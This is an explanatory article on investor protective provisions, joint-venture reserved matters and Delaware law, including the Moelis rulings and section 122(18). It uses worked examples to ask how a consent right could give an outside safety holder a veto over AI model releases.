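# Investor protective provisions and reserved matters as templates for vetoes over AI model releases

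## What are protective provisions and reserved matters?

Protective provisions and reserved matters are lists of actions that a company may not take until a named party outside its management agrees. Venture capital funds, which buy minority stakes in young companies, usually get theirs as protective provisions in the company's founding document. Partners in a joint venture, a business they set up together, tend to call theirs reserved matters and put them in the contract between them. Both give the named party a consent right, or veto, which lets it stop a listed action by withholding agreement.

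Protective provisions and reserved matters deal mostly with money and ownership, such as issuing new shares or selling the company. Management normally decides whether to launch a product. A newer question, which takes some company law to answer, is whether these provisions could also cover the launch of an AI model, with the veto held for the sake of safety.

### Who decides what

Shareholders (stockholders, in American usage) own a company. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day. Many American start-ups are Delaware companies. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore grant consent rights.

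Stockholders do not run the business, as Open Casebook explains, and they have no right to give orders to staff. They vote on directors and on a few fundamental acts, such as mergers and changes to the charter. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, the board is responsible for business plans, strategy, and hiring and firing executives. The board also has authority over product launches, though it may well leave them to the officers.

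Courts usually won't step in either. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, they do not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted carefully and in good faith. An investor therefore has no case merely because they think a launch is foolish.

### Two kinds of stock, two kinds of document

Founders and employees typically hold common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights. In NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter, the common stock's rights to votes, dividends and sale proceeds all give way to the rights of the preferred. (NVCA is the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body. Its lawyers review the models about once a year, according to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page, so the wording shifts between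 editions.)

Suppose a bicycle lock company called Kestrel is owned 60% by its founders, 10% by its employees and 30% by a venture fund, which paid $10 million for its shares, all of them preferred stock. Kestrel uses the simplest payout option in NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), with no multiple on the investment. If someone buys the company, the fund takes either its $10 million back or 30% of the price, whichever is greater. The fund would get $30 million from a $100 million offer. It would get $10 million from a $12 million offer, leaving $2 million for the founders and employees. The fund might be content with the second offer, but the founders would hate it.

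Protective provisions are normally in the charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, which a Delaware company files with the state. The law firm Gesmer notes that the charter is the only document in the NVCA set that goes to a government agency. A stockholder agreement is a private contract between the company and some or all of its stockholders. It can also give investors extensive governance rights. A 2024 opinion by Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery describes investors who had their company sign such a contract before taking it public. The nearest equivalents in English law are the articles of association and the shareholders' agreement.

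### Why a minority asks for a list

The legal publisher Mondaq, writing about Indian joint ventures, describes a statute that requires more than 50% of the vote for some shareholder decisions and at least 75% for others. Two partners with 50% each rarely bother with reserved matters, because neither can pass anything alone. A partner with 51% can pass any decision that needs a simple majority, and a partner with 76% can pass every shareholder decision.

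Kestrel's fund is in a similar position. On most questions its preferred stock votes together with the common stock, and the founders' 60% outvotes its 30%. Protective provisions require the written consent of the requisite holders, but only for the actions they list. The charter defines the requisite holders by a voting threshold, which Mancero (2021), in *Founders' Cheatsheet*, says is usually more than half of the preferred stock. Kestrel's fund owns all the preferred stock, so it alone can grant or refuse consent, and the founders cannot override it.

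*When Should Control Be Shared?*, an economic analysis in the journal *Management Science*, gives one reason to ask for a veto over listed actions rather than more board seats. A party with a few board seats can still lose the vote on the one thing it cares about. Requiring a very large board majority for every decision would fix that, but it could cause deadlock over everything else, including matters where management's interests and everyone else's already agree. A veto over listed actions applies only where the parties expect to clash.

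Another reason to use reserved matters in joint ventures is that they go to the shareholders, so each partner can consider them inside its own organisation. The English law firm Foot Anstey's *Joint Ventures* guide contrasts this with leaving the decision to the director that partner appointed.

### Four powers over one launch

Kestrel now plans to launch an electronic lock in March. An engineer has told the fund that anyone with a cheap radio can open it. The founders control three of the five board seats.

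If the fund has a notice right, it learns of the launch in advance but cannot stop it. Ordinary information rights give the fund less. Under the NVCA model term sheet, the company sends larger investors regular financial statements and, thirty days before each financial year ends, a budget for the next one. The fund might guess at the lock from a line about new tooling. A proper notice right would name the event and set how many days in advance the company must report it. The fund could use those days to argue with the founders or rally other stockholders.

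A consultation right lets an investor discuss decisions with a company's management. Under NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), an investor with no director on the board may "consult with and advise management", receive the board's papers and address the board about its concerns. The letter exists because of American pension law. A fund that manages pension money can avoid some burdensome rules if, among other things, it has contractual rights to participate substantially in managing the companies it invests in, or to substantially influence their management. The rights in the letter help a fund meet that test, but they don't let it delay a product release by even one day. The board may also withhold papers, on legal advice, to protect highly confidential information, which might well include a security flaw in an unreleased product.

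A consent right would let the fund block a listed action without persuading any directors. If the list included "the launch of any electronic lock", Kestrel would need the fund's written agreement before March.

An investor may also have the right to appoint directors, which can be weaker than a consent right or much stronger, depending on how many seats it covers. If the fund appoints one of the five directors, she can see the plans and argue against the launch, but the other four can outvote her. She also can't simply follow the fund's wishes. Delaware directors owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders. In England, as Foot Anstey explains, a director must promote the success of the company for its members as a whole, while a shareholder may vote in its own interest. If the fund could appoint three of the five directors, they would have far more power than any veto gives, because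 they could delay the launch, order a redesign or replace the chief executive.

Real deals combine these powers. Shoosmiths' *Management controls*, an English law firm's guide, covers investor directors, board observers, investor consents and information rights together as typical term sheet provisions. The NVCA term sheet also has an optional hybrid, a list of decisions that need the vote of at least one director chosen by the preferred holders. One item on the list is to "enter new lines of business", which is about as close as the standard form comes to covering a product launch. Lawyers could argue over whether an electronic lock is a new line of business for a company that makes mechanical ones, but the second version of that electronic lock almost certainly isn't. The director casting the vote is also bound by a director's duties.

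### It can stop an act and cannot order one

If the fund has its consent right and refuses, the locks stay in the warehouse. The fund still cannot make Kestrel repair the flaw or hire a security tester, and the founders can shelve the product, redesign it or ask again in April. They can also do anything the list leaves out. For example, if the clause covers only "launch", they might try lending two hundred locks to friendly bicycle shops.

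Accountants make the same distinction when they decide whether one company controls another. Under the international standard IFRS 10, an investor has power over a company if it can direct the activities that most affect the company's returns. An investor with only protective rights does not have this power and, according to a passage quoted in the IFRS Foundation's *Protective rights* paper, cannot prevent someone else from having it.

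That is a little too simple, because someone who can refuse can also set conditions for agreeing. The fund may well get Kestrel to fix the radio flaw by offering to sign once the work is done. It also matters what the veto covers. The law firm Werksmans, describing draft guidelines from South Africa's competition authority, separates ordinary investor protections, such as a say over new share capital or winding up, from what competition lawyers call "negative control", where a minority can veto strategic or operational decisions such as the annual budget or the business plan. A veto over product launches looks much more like a veto over the business plan than an ordinary investor protection.

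### Why agree in advance on who decides

In practice, Kestrel and the fund could not have written down on day one which locks the company may sell and under what conditions. The economist Oliver Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, asks the reader to imagine IBM and Microsoft in 1980 trying to agree on what should happen if the internet took off. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover every future event. The parties can still agree on who will decide when an event the contract doesn't cover arises.

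Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton built the best-known model of this in 1992, and Hart illustrates it with numbers. An entrepreneur owns 10% of a project's cash flows and an investor owns 90%. The entrepreneur also gets a private benefit worth $100 from running the project, such as pride or reputation. Closing the project now would save $200, which is more than the $100 lost, so closing is better overall. But the entrepreneur's share of the saving is only $20, so he would keep the project going if the decision were his. The investor would close it because her share is $180.

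Now suppose the saving is $80. Carrying on is better overall, and the entrepreneur would do so, but the investor would still close the project to get her $72. So neither of them is the right person to decide in every case.

They could bargain. In the first case the investor could pay the entrepreneur between $80 and $180 to close down, and both would gain. In the second case the entrepreneur would have to pay the investor, but he probably couldn't, because he needed an investor for lack of money. So it matters who holds the right at the start. Aghion and Bolton propose letting control depend on events: the investor decides when pursuing cash does little harm, and the entrepreneur decides when it would destroy a lot of what he values. Venture contracts look roughly like this. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 companies, in which the funds took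 full control when a company did badly and gave up most of their control when it did very well. Hart admits that the model does not strictly predict that direction, since a very successful company may also have outgrown its founder.

In Aghion and Bolton's model, control passes as a whole from one side to the other. The model in *When Should Control Be Shared?* is a better fit for a veto, which covers only particular actions. In that model, only management can propose projects. Some projects create value and some destroy it, and each also shifts wealth from an outside party to management. The outsider does not always know how much. Giving the outsider a veto stops all the bad projects but also some good ones, because an outsider who cannot see the size of the transfer may turn down a fair offer. Without a veto, every good project goes ahead and so do some of the bad ones.

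How many good projects a veto blocks depends on how uncertain the outsider is about the size of the transfer. In the model, a veto blocks no good project as long as the average transfer exceeds the smallest possible transfer by no more than the project's total gain. Suppose a project creates $10 million, split equally before any transfer. If the transfer is equally likely to be any amount from $6 million to $18 million, the average is $12 million. That is $6 million above the minimum, which is less than the $10 million gain, so every good project goes ahead. If the range is instead $6 million to $34 million, the average is $20 million. That is $14 million above the minimum, which is more than the gain, so some good projects are blocked. A veto does less damage when its holder is well informed, and it is more valuable when management's proposals are more often bad.

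### What would change if a launch joined the list

Directors now decide on launches, and courts mostly defer to them. If launches were a reserved matter, a party that does not run the business could block one without having to win a vote.

A veto over launches would also come up more often, because a company sells itself once, if ever, but may launch products several times a year. Each launch would be another chance to block something good. It is harder to tell when a product has launched than when a company has been sold, as the example of the two hundred borrowed locks suggests.

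The economic argument also needs adjusting for AI companies. In the economic models, the investor protects her own money and shares in the gain when a good project goes ahead. For an AI company, the listed action would be a release, meaning that the company makes a model available to people outside it. The veto would belong to a safety holder, a person or body with a consent right over releases to protect safety rather than its own investment. The holder would be protecting people who are not party to the contract, and might lose nothing by refusing a harmless release. Can a tool that investors built to protect their own stakes do that job, and would an AI company that depends on investors agree to it?

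## What do the lists cover, and how is a clause put together?

American venture lawyers commonly start from the protective provisions in NVCA's model charter. The list has no item for product launches, and the closest is an optional item on digital tokens.

The wording below comes from the September 2023 edition, though NVCA published a newer one on 2 October 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* (2025) highlights three changes in the newer edition, all in other documents in the set. In plain English, the clause opens by barring the company, while enough preferred stock exists, from carrying out any act on the list by any route unless the requisite holders agree. An act without their agreement has no effect.

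### The words before the list

The veto lasts only while at least a stated number of preferred shares "are outstanding", meaning that investors still hold them. The parties set the number, which in one real charter in the NVCA style is 5,203,483 Series B shares (a series is a batch of preferred stock, usually from one round of investment). If holders convert their shares into common stock and the total falls below that figure, the veto ends without a vote. This makes sense for investors, because a fund with only a few shares left has little at stake but could still hold up a sale. The threshold makes less sense for a safety holder, whose reasons for objecting don't depend on how many shares are left.

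The ban applies to "the Corporation", not to the founders as individuals. Several items mention subsidiaries separately to cover them too. Some investors feared that managers would get around the item on digital tokens by issuing tokens personally, so NVCA's drafters suggest that managers also promise not to issue them, either in the voting agreement or in their employment contracts.

The clause bars the company from doing a listed act "directly or indirectly", then names legal routes it covers, including amendment, merger and recapitalization. Suppose the founders of Kestrel, the bicycle lock company, want to remove the fund's vetoes. They can't amend the charter without the fund's consent, so they set up an empty company, Kestrel Two, whose charter has no vetoes, and merge Kestrel into it. The fund's preferred shares become shares of Kestrel Two, and the vetoes are gone without any amendment.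 Because the clause also names mergers, the founders need the fund's consent for this too. The drafters wanted to catch deals that have no economic substance and exist only to get around the preferred stock's terms, because Delaware courts had allowed some of them.

The company needs consent to "effect" an act, so the board can vote for a sale before the fund has agreed to it. The 2020 edition also barred the company from consenting to a sale or merger. The drafters removed that because a board sometimes has to approve a deal before it asks the stockholders, and it was unclear whether the board's own vote was a breach. If launches were on the list under the same verb, Kestrel could probably build the locks and book the advertising before asking the fund, and a refusal at that point would be very expensive.

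The requisite holders must consent, in writing or by a vote, in addition to any other vote that the law or the charter requires. The threshold can move the veto from one investor to another. Say Kestrel's fund holds 3 million preferred shares, and a second fund buys 4 million new ones. If the charter requires a simple majority of all the preferred stock, the second fund now decides alone. The new shares probably needed the consent of Kestrel's fund, so it could have asked then for a separate vote of its own series. According to *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of nine venture markets, separate series votes tend to appear in later American deals, when investors who paid very different prices want different things. In Hong Kong, each series often has to approve.

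NVCA's optional closing words make any act without consent "null and void ab initio", or void from the start. The drafters added them in response to a 2010 decision in which a Delaware judge refused to unwind debt notes that a company had issued in breach of a consent right. The words suit share issues and mergers, which exist only in law, but declaring a sale void would not bring back a lock that Kestrel has sold and somebody has fixed to a bicycle.

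### What the standard items protect

The table gives the items in the 2023 model charter, with an asterisk where the whole item is optional.

| Act that needs consent | What the investor fears |
|---|---|
| Dissolving, selling or merging the company | A sale that comes too early or too cheaply, or a merger that swaps the preferred stock for something worse |
| Changing the charter or bylaws | The majority rewrites the investor's rights |
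| Issuing stock that ranks equal to or above the preferred | Newcomers collect their money first |
| Changing the number of shares the company may issue | The investor's percentage shrinks |
| Issuing digital tokens* | The company sells a new kind of asset and the investor gets no share of it |
| Buying back shares or paying dividends | Cash leaves for the founders |
| Creating or enlarging a staff share plan* | The investor's percentage shrinks |
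| Borrowing above a set amount | Lenders rank ahead of every shareholder |
| Creating part-owned subsidiaries, or selling a subsidiary's shares or main assets | The valuable part of the business moves out of reach |
| Changing the size of the board or the directors' votes* | The investor's board seat counts for less |

The item on new stock covers a case that the item on charter changes generally would not. Under Delaware law, creating stock that ranks above the existing preferred does not generally count as a change that harms the existing preferred, even though it can cost the fund a lot of money. Suppose Kestrel sells $20 million of new stock with first claim on any sale price, and a buyer later pays $25 million for the company. The new investors take $20 million and the fund gets the remaining $5 million, half of what it put in. Without the new stock, the fund would have received its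 full $10 million from the same sale.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers treat the unbracketed items in NVCA's list as generally accepted in American deals and the bracketed ones as negotiable. *Venture Capital 2025* (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter list of what customarily needs stockholder approval: mergers and asset sales, winding up, stock ranking equal or senior to the investors' own, harmful charter changes, and dividends. None of these items concerns what the company makes or sells.

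*Covenants in Venture Capital Contracts* (Bengtsson, 2011) argues that venture funds, which are shareholders and have other ways to influence a company, also want vetoes because preferred stock is partly like a loan. Kestrel's fund gets its $10 million back before the founders get anything, so in a bad year it might prefer a safe sale while the founders would rather gamble. Bengtsson found that contracts with higher fixed payoffs had 1.6 more covenants, the promises that give the fund its vetoes, than contracts with lower ones. This correlation doesn't settle the motive, but it fits the list, which mostly protects a claim to money. A dangerous lock would hurt both the fund and the founders, so the fund has had less reason to demand a say over it.

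### What joint ventures add

Joint-venture partners want a say in more of the business than venture investors do. According to *Joint Ventures 2025* (Bakar, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a partner who does not manage the venture can usually block mergers, new partners and transfers of ownership, as a venture investor might, and also the budget, the business plan, new debt, and starting or settling a lawsuit.

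Suppose Kestrel sets up a venture with a maker of electric bicycles, which takes 30%. The schedule of reserved matters at the back of their agreement might include these operating items:

- The annual budget. Without a veto, Kestrel could commit the venture to spending that the bicycle maker then has to help fund.
- The business plan, which sets where the venture will sell and what it will develop.
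- A change of business. The bicycle maker agreed to lock electric bicycles and may not want to own part of a car alarm company, least of all one that uses its own technology.
- Large contracts, and any contract between the venture and one of its owners. Kestrel could otherwise drain the profits by selling the venture overpriced steel.

The partners then have to sort decisions by level. Gibson Dunn's *Joint Venture Governance Best Practices for JV Board Directors and Dealmakers* (2022) divides them into matters for the shareholders, matters for the board, and matters that the board leaves to management. Ankura, a consultancy that advises on joint ventures, makes a related distinction in *Who's in Charge?* (2020). Foundational decisions, such as amending the agreement or dissolving the venture, often go to the owners, while business decisions, such as budgets and major investments, often go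 to the venture's board.

Ordinary companies occasionally sign lists as long as these. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed one with its founder, and the contract was later litigated. According to the *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025), the directors needed the founder's advance approval for virtually anything they might want to do, including setting the budget and business plan, entering new lines of business, and hiring or firing key officers.

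### Thresholds and adjectives

A veto over every contract would require the holder to approve even routine purchases, so lawyers set a threshold. In Alcoa World Alumina and Chemicals, a 60–40 mining and refining venture, acquisitions and disposals worth $50 million or more need the minority partner's approval. So do smaller ones that are likely to change production by more than a set amount. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Small Stake, Big Voice*, which describes the venture, advises minority partners to offer such limits themselves, because a majority partner will more readily grant a veto that rarely applies.

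The production test measures what a deal would do to the business and ignores the price, so a cheap deal with large effects still needs consent. A veto over AI releases would need a similar test, because a model's price is a poor indicator of what people could do with it.

A company can try to avoid any numerical threshold by splitting a large deal into smaller ones. If contracts above $1 million need consent, Kestrel can sign two for $600,000 each without it. NVCA's item on a subsidiary's assets deals with this by covering a sale "in a single transaction or series of related transactions".

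Other items use descriptive wording where a number would be too crude. A partner may have a veto over "material" contracts, and a fund may have one over charter changes that "adversely" affect its stock. NVCA's optional wording on debt exempts trade bills and bank credit lines "in the ordinary course of business". Words like these cover cases nobody thought of, such as a small contract that gives away a key patent. But while both sides can check a number, management usually decides first whether a contract is material, and the partner may hear about it only afterwards.

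### Directors or shareholders?

Some items in the model charter need the board's approval instead of the investors' consent, and the parties can require that the investors' own directors vote in favour. NVCA's drafters call this a common compromise between full investor consent and an ordinary board vote.

The choice matters because a director, unlike the fund, owes duties to the company and all its stockholders. If the fund's director thinks the staff share plan is good for Kestrel, she should approve it, even if the fund would prefer to keep its percentage from shrinking. Bennett and colleagues note that companies and investors may think carefully about which matters go to which group for this reason.

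Morrison Foerster's lawyers find that operating matters mostly go to the directors in most of the nine markets, and Hong Kong's model term sheet puts a change of principal business on the directors' list. The lawyers also describe "backdoor" rights, where a clause elsewhere in the documents requires an investor's director to approve something, such as the annual budget. NVCA removed several of these rights in October 2024. Its October 2025 model Investors' Rights Agreement (NVCA, 2025) has the company submit the annual budget and business plan to the board for approval by an ordinary vote. So under that form, Kestrel's fund has no veto over the business plan unless it negotiates one.

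Founders would find a launch veto at director level easier to accept. It would also be weaker, because a director who thought a model was dangerous to outsiders but very profitable would have to explain why blocking it was good for the company.

### How common are operating vetoes?

Ankura's evidence suggests that reserved matters are common in joint ventures. Ankura reviewed 30 agreements between equal partners for *Who's in Charge?* and looked at 38 decisions. All 30 agreements required both partners to approve amendments, and 87% expressly required both to approve a new partner. Almost all also required both to agree on a broad range of business decisions. Partners with 40–49% stakes were less likely to have approval rights over plans and budgets.

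*Small Stake, Big Voice*, also from Ankura, covered 35 decisions across 55 agreements with a minority partner. More than 40% of the minority partners could veto material investments. They were at least as likely to have approval rights over regular business, such as contracts with outsiders, as over fundamental matters, such as ending the venture. The size of the stake did not predict which decisions a minority partner could block. This can be reconciled with the result for equal partners if rights jump at 50% but differ little between 15% and 35%. With only 55 agreements, the tests could also have missed a moderate link between stake size and veto rights.

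Ankura is paid to advise such partners, and its reviews cover what agreements contain but not how often anyone refuses consent. Neither article gives a figure for product launches. Still, the reviews show that it is not unusual for a minority owner to have a veto over operations.

The matters that venture capital investors can veto vary by country. In Morrison Foerster's comparison, investors' lists commonly extend to operating matters in Singapore, Hong Kong, mainland China, Latin America and Germany, while lists in the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel mostly stop at major corporate decisions. These are lawyers' impressions of their own markets, not a count of contracts, but they suggest that the short American list reflects bargaining power and habit more than any limit on what a veto can cover. The firm attributes the founder-friendly American terms to intense competition for good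 companies.

### Where a launch would fall

Most of NVCA's items concern structural acts, which change the company's shares, charter, board, owners or existence. Operating acts are what a company does with its money and people, such as setting budgets, signing contracts and hiring. Borrowing falls between the two, but a product launch is plainly an operating act.

This affects how well a veto works, as well as who will agree to it. A structural veto gets a lot of help from outsiders who would suffer if the act turned out to be void. A Delaware merger, for example, takes effect through a filing with the state, and the buyer's lawyers will want to see the fund's signature before they pay. A launch veto would get almost no such help, because someone buying a bicycle lock or opening an account to use an AI model will not ask whether the fund agreed to the launch.

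A few existing items might still cover a launch by accident. If Kestrel had to borrow heavily to make the electronic lock, the debt item would apply. If a subsidiary owned the design and little else, an exclusive licence of that design to another manufacturer could need consent. Selling the lock to the public or letting the public use an AI model would not, because no customer gets exclusive rights.

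A veto over the business plan looks more promising, but it may not stop a launch if a flaw is found after the plan is approved. Suppose Kestrel's fund had negotiated such a veto. In December it approves a plan that includes money for tooling and has sales of a new product starting in March. In February the engineer finds that a cheap radio opens the lock, but the fund has already consented to the plan. A further veto over material departures from the plan wouldn't help, because a March launch follows the plan and postponing it might be the departure that needs the fund's consent.

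Suppose the engineer finds the flaw in November. The fund can refuse the plan, but it would be rejecting the whole year's plan because of one lock. Budget disagreements are fairly common. In Ankura's benchmarking of joint-venture partners, 58% could not agree on the coming year's budget. In 30% of the equal partnerships that Ankura reviewed, last year's budget carries over until the partners agree, which keeps the business running and might well leave enough money to ship the lock.

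Vetoes over budgets and changes of business fit AI releases less well. Once a company has trained a model, it can publish the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, for almost nothing. A budget veto would therefore give its holder a say over the expensive training but possibly none over the release. A veto over changes of business is no better, because releasing models is already part of an AI company's business.

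If the list doesn't mention launches, the rest of the agreement may not settle who decides on them. Ankura found that 61% of the equal partnerships had no rule for decisions that the agreement did not specify. It recommends adding a sentence that leaves day-to-day operations to management, which would give management a good argument that a launch is its decision.

Investment contracts do mention launches, but usually as something the investor wants. *Small Stake, Big Voice* suggests that partners agree on a product road map before they sign. In 2025, NVCA added to its model purchase agreement a form of staged financing in which investors pay part of the money only when the company reaches a milestone. Foley & Lardner's examples of milestones include launching version 2.0 of a product. The firm asks what should happen if an investor's approval rights stop the company from reaching a milestone.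 An AI company with a release veto and staged funding would face this problem, because the safety holder could also cut off the next payment by refusing consent.

A launch veto would therefore need its own item. The item on digital tokens is a partial precedent. NVCA added it in its first update since 2014, as JD Supra reported, which shows that the list can grow to cover a new technology. The item is also thorough, covering any attempt to "sell, issue, sponsor, create or distribute" tokens, including pre-sales and attempts by subsidiaries. But tokens are also a way of raising money, and the item was written because investors had the usual reasons to worry about who would get that money, not to protect token buyers.

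Ankura describes an arrangement that comes closer in one respect. Two partners in an aerospace and defence venture kept arguing over which opportunities belonged to the venture, so they created an independent director's seat with sole authority to decide that question and no other vote. A safety holder would need similarly narrow authority, but over a harder question, and the company might have a great deal of money at stake in the decision.

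## Where must a consent right be written to bind the company?

A release veto could go in the company's charter, in a stockholder agreement, or in an ordinary commercial contract with an outsider. In Delaware, this choice can determine whether the veto is valid. In 2024 a judge struck down eighteen vetoes in a stockholder agreement that would probably have been valid in the company's charter. The legislature has since allowed companies to make such agreements, but only with current or prospective stockholders.

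### Writing it into the charter

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code lets a charter limit the board's control of the business, or even transfer board powers to other people. A safety holder needs only a veto, and section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit the directors' powers in any way that state law doesn't forbid. Under section 151, a company can create a class of stock with special rights, as long as the charter states them. So a company could create a class whose only right is to approve or refuse AI releases. That right could depend on an outsider's findings, such as a testing laboratory's report, because section 102(d) lets charter terms depend on a determination by "any person or body".

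Many charters let the board create this stock without a stockholder vote. Under this "blank check" authority, the board designs a new series of preferred stock and files a certificate with the state. But the authority has to cover the right in question. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, recounts how the chief executive of STAAR Surgical guaranteed the company's debts in return for preferred stock with extra votes. Two years later he used those votes to replace directors. The charter's list of rights that the board could attach to new stock didn't include voting rights, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred stock gave him none. Laster thinks the case would be decided differently today, but a safety holder would be unwise to rely on that.

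Laster also doubts that special stock rights can require a board to act. They can include a veto, but a duty to hand over test results probably belongs in a separate charter provision.

Stockholders can always amend a charter, so the holder of a consent right needs to know who votes on amendments. Suppose an AI company called Tern is owned like Kestrel, with its founders holding 60% and a venture fund holding 30%, all in preferred stock. The board proposes an amendment to delete the fund's release veto. Under section 242(b) of the Delaware Code, the amendment needs a majority of all the outstanding stock, which the founders have, and a majority of any class with a right to vote separately.

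A class of stock gets its own vote on any amendment that changes the number of shares the company may issue in that class, changes the shares' par value (a nominal price), or worsens the class's powers, preferences or special rights (Troutman Pepper, 2023). Deleting the veto would take a special right away from the preferred stock, so the founders would also need the fund's vote.

The charter must expressly state the right. Stockholders of Fox and Snap claimed they were entitled to a class vote on amendments that limited their ability to sue. Reed Smith's *No Express Right, No Class Vote* explains that they lost because neither company's charter expressly gave their stock a right to sue. A veto that exists only in a side contract has the same problem, since it is not in the charter either.

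The right must also belong to a class. If Tern's charter required an outside institute's approval for each release without attaching that right to any stock, the founders could delete the requirement with their 60%. Section 102(b)(4) allows Tern to prevent this by requiring a larger vote for that amendment, even a unanimous one. Either way, the clause should also cover mergers, as NVCA's model does.

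### The Moelis agreement

Kenneth Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. He had 96.8% of the votes then, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), so he had little need for a veto. But a founder loses votes as he sells shares, and a contract can stay in force after those votes are gone. Just before the offering, the company signed an agreement with him and entities he controlled.

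Under the agreement, the board needed prior written approval for eighteen kinds of action. Some would be familiar to any venture investor, such as mergers, new preferred stock and borrowing more than $20 million. Others reached much further into running the business, such as material contracts and starting or settling material lawsuits. The board couldn't rename the company or change its financial year without permission. Other terms required the directors to recommend his board candidates to stockholders and, if one left the board, to fill the seat with another of his choices.

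The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund bought shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. It brought a facial challenge, which attacks the terms as written, rather than an as-applied challenge, which attacks a particular use of a right, such as a single refusal.

Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for the fund in February 2024, using a two-step test that Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* describes. A court first asks whether the contract is an internal governance arrangement or an external commercial agreement. Some distinction like this is necessary because nearly every contract restricts a company somehow. A bank may lend to Kestrel on condition that Kestrel borrows from nobody else, but that doesn't give the bank a role in Kestrel's governance. Section 141(a) applies only if the contract is an internal arrangement meant to restrict the board.

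If it is, the court applies a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) and asks whether the term "tends to limit in a substantial way the freedom of director decisions" on management policy. Laster found that five of the eight challenged provisions failed, including the one with the eighteen vetoes. With those vetoes in place, he wrote, "the Board is not really a board." Moelis kept his right to designate board candidates and have the company nominate them.

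Laster struck down the vetoes as a package and didn't decide whether a shorter list might be valid. So even in 2024, a stockholder agreement with a single veto over releases might have been upheld, although it would have been harder to defend at a company whose main business is releasing models.

The vetoes failed largely because they were written in a stockholder agreement instead of the charter. Goodwin advised in *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) that most or all of the invalid terms would have been valid in the charter. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the Chancery decision cast doubt on thousands of existing stockholder agreements.

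### Section 122(18)

The legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company make contracts that restrict its own actions or require somebody's consent to them, "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It comes with conditions:

- The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or a beneficial owner of stock (someone who owns it through a bank or broker, for example), and must be contracting in that capacity.
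- The company must get something in return. The board sets the minimum, which can be as little as a promise by the stockholder to do something or refrain from doing it.
- The company doesn't have to obey a term that conflicts with its charter, or one that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

The party whose consent the company needs doesn't have to sign the contract. The section allows approval by "1 or more persons or bodies", and its examples (directors, stockholders, the board) don't look like a complete list.

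The new section covers older agreements, but it doesn't affect lawsuits that were already pending or over when it took effect. The Moelis case was pending, so the section didn't apply to it. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* calls the section retroactive, while Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) says it is not, but the disagreement is mostly over the word.

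The charter's priority over the contract could hurt a safety holder. Suppose Tern's fund has its release veto only in a stockholder agreement, and the founders use their 60% to amend the charter so that no release needs the consent of anyone outside the board. The contract now conflicts with the charter, and under the section's wording the fund may be unable to enforce its veto. The fund would get no class vote on the amendment, because its veto was never in the charter. An amendment that merely empowers the board to release models wouldn't override the veto, since under the section such a provision doesn't create a conflict. As a precaution, the agreement could also require the fund's consent to charter amendments, so that the fund can go to court before the vote.

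Some academics object to the section altogether. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It* argues that it will frustrate the corporation's purpose of fostering long-term investment. A company can now sign away much of its board's authority without a stockholder vote, even if the contract is about safety.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision. It held that even if the terms conflicted with section 141(a), they were voidable and not void, so they stood unless a court set them aside, and a challenge brought too late could fail. Terms are void only if there were "no lawful means" of reaching the same arrangement, and Moelis could lawfully have put these terms in its charter.

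The court then held that the pension fund had sued too late under laches, a doctrine that bars a claim after unreasonable delay that harms the other side. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss) explains that time began to run when the company signed and disclosed the agreement in 2014. The court applied a three-year statute of limitations by analogy, which made the fund about six years late. It rejected the fund's argument that the agreement broke the law anew each day it stayed in force, because the only wrongful act the fund alleged was the signing. The court also presumed that the delay had harmed the company, and it cancelled a $6 million award of legal fees.

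The court did not decide whether the eighteen vetoes violated section 141(a). It also left open whether the fund had standing and whether, as the company argued, it had sued too early. Moelis stockholders can still bring an as-applied challenge if someone uses a veto in a way they think unlawful. The court did not replace the two-step test with a different reading of section 141(a), so a stockholder who sues promptly over a contract outside section 122(18) could still rely on that test.

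The ruling favors vetoes written into charters. The pension fund had argued that a charter could require consent only for major corporate actions and couldn't intrude on the board's deliberations. A release veto would probably fail under that rule. In *Dollens*, Laster concludes that the Supreme Court rejected the argument by implication when it held that all eighteen items could have gone in the charter. He infers that a charter veto can be very detailed and that no core board power is exempt from one. He infers a good deal from what the court left unsaid, and another judge might infer less, but it would be hard to accept a charter veto over the company's budget and reject one over its product releases.

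The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026) applied the ruling in May. A stockholder had challenged three consent rights more than three years after the company signed the agreement, and conceded that her facial claims were too late. Her as-applied claim failed because she hadn't alleged that anyone had used the rights. An as-applied challenge to a safety holder's veto would therefore become possible once the holder refuses a release.

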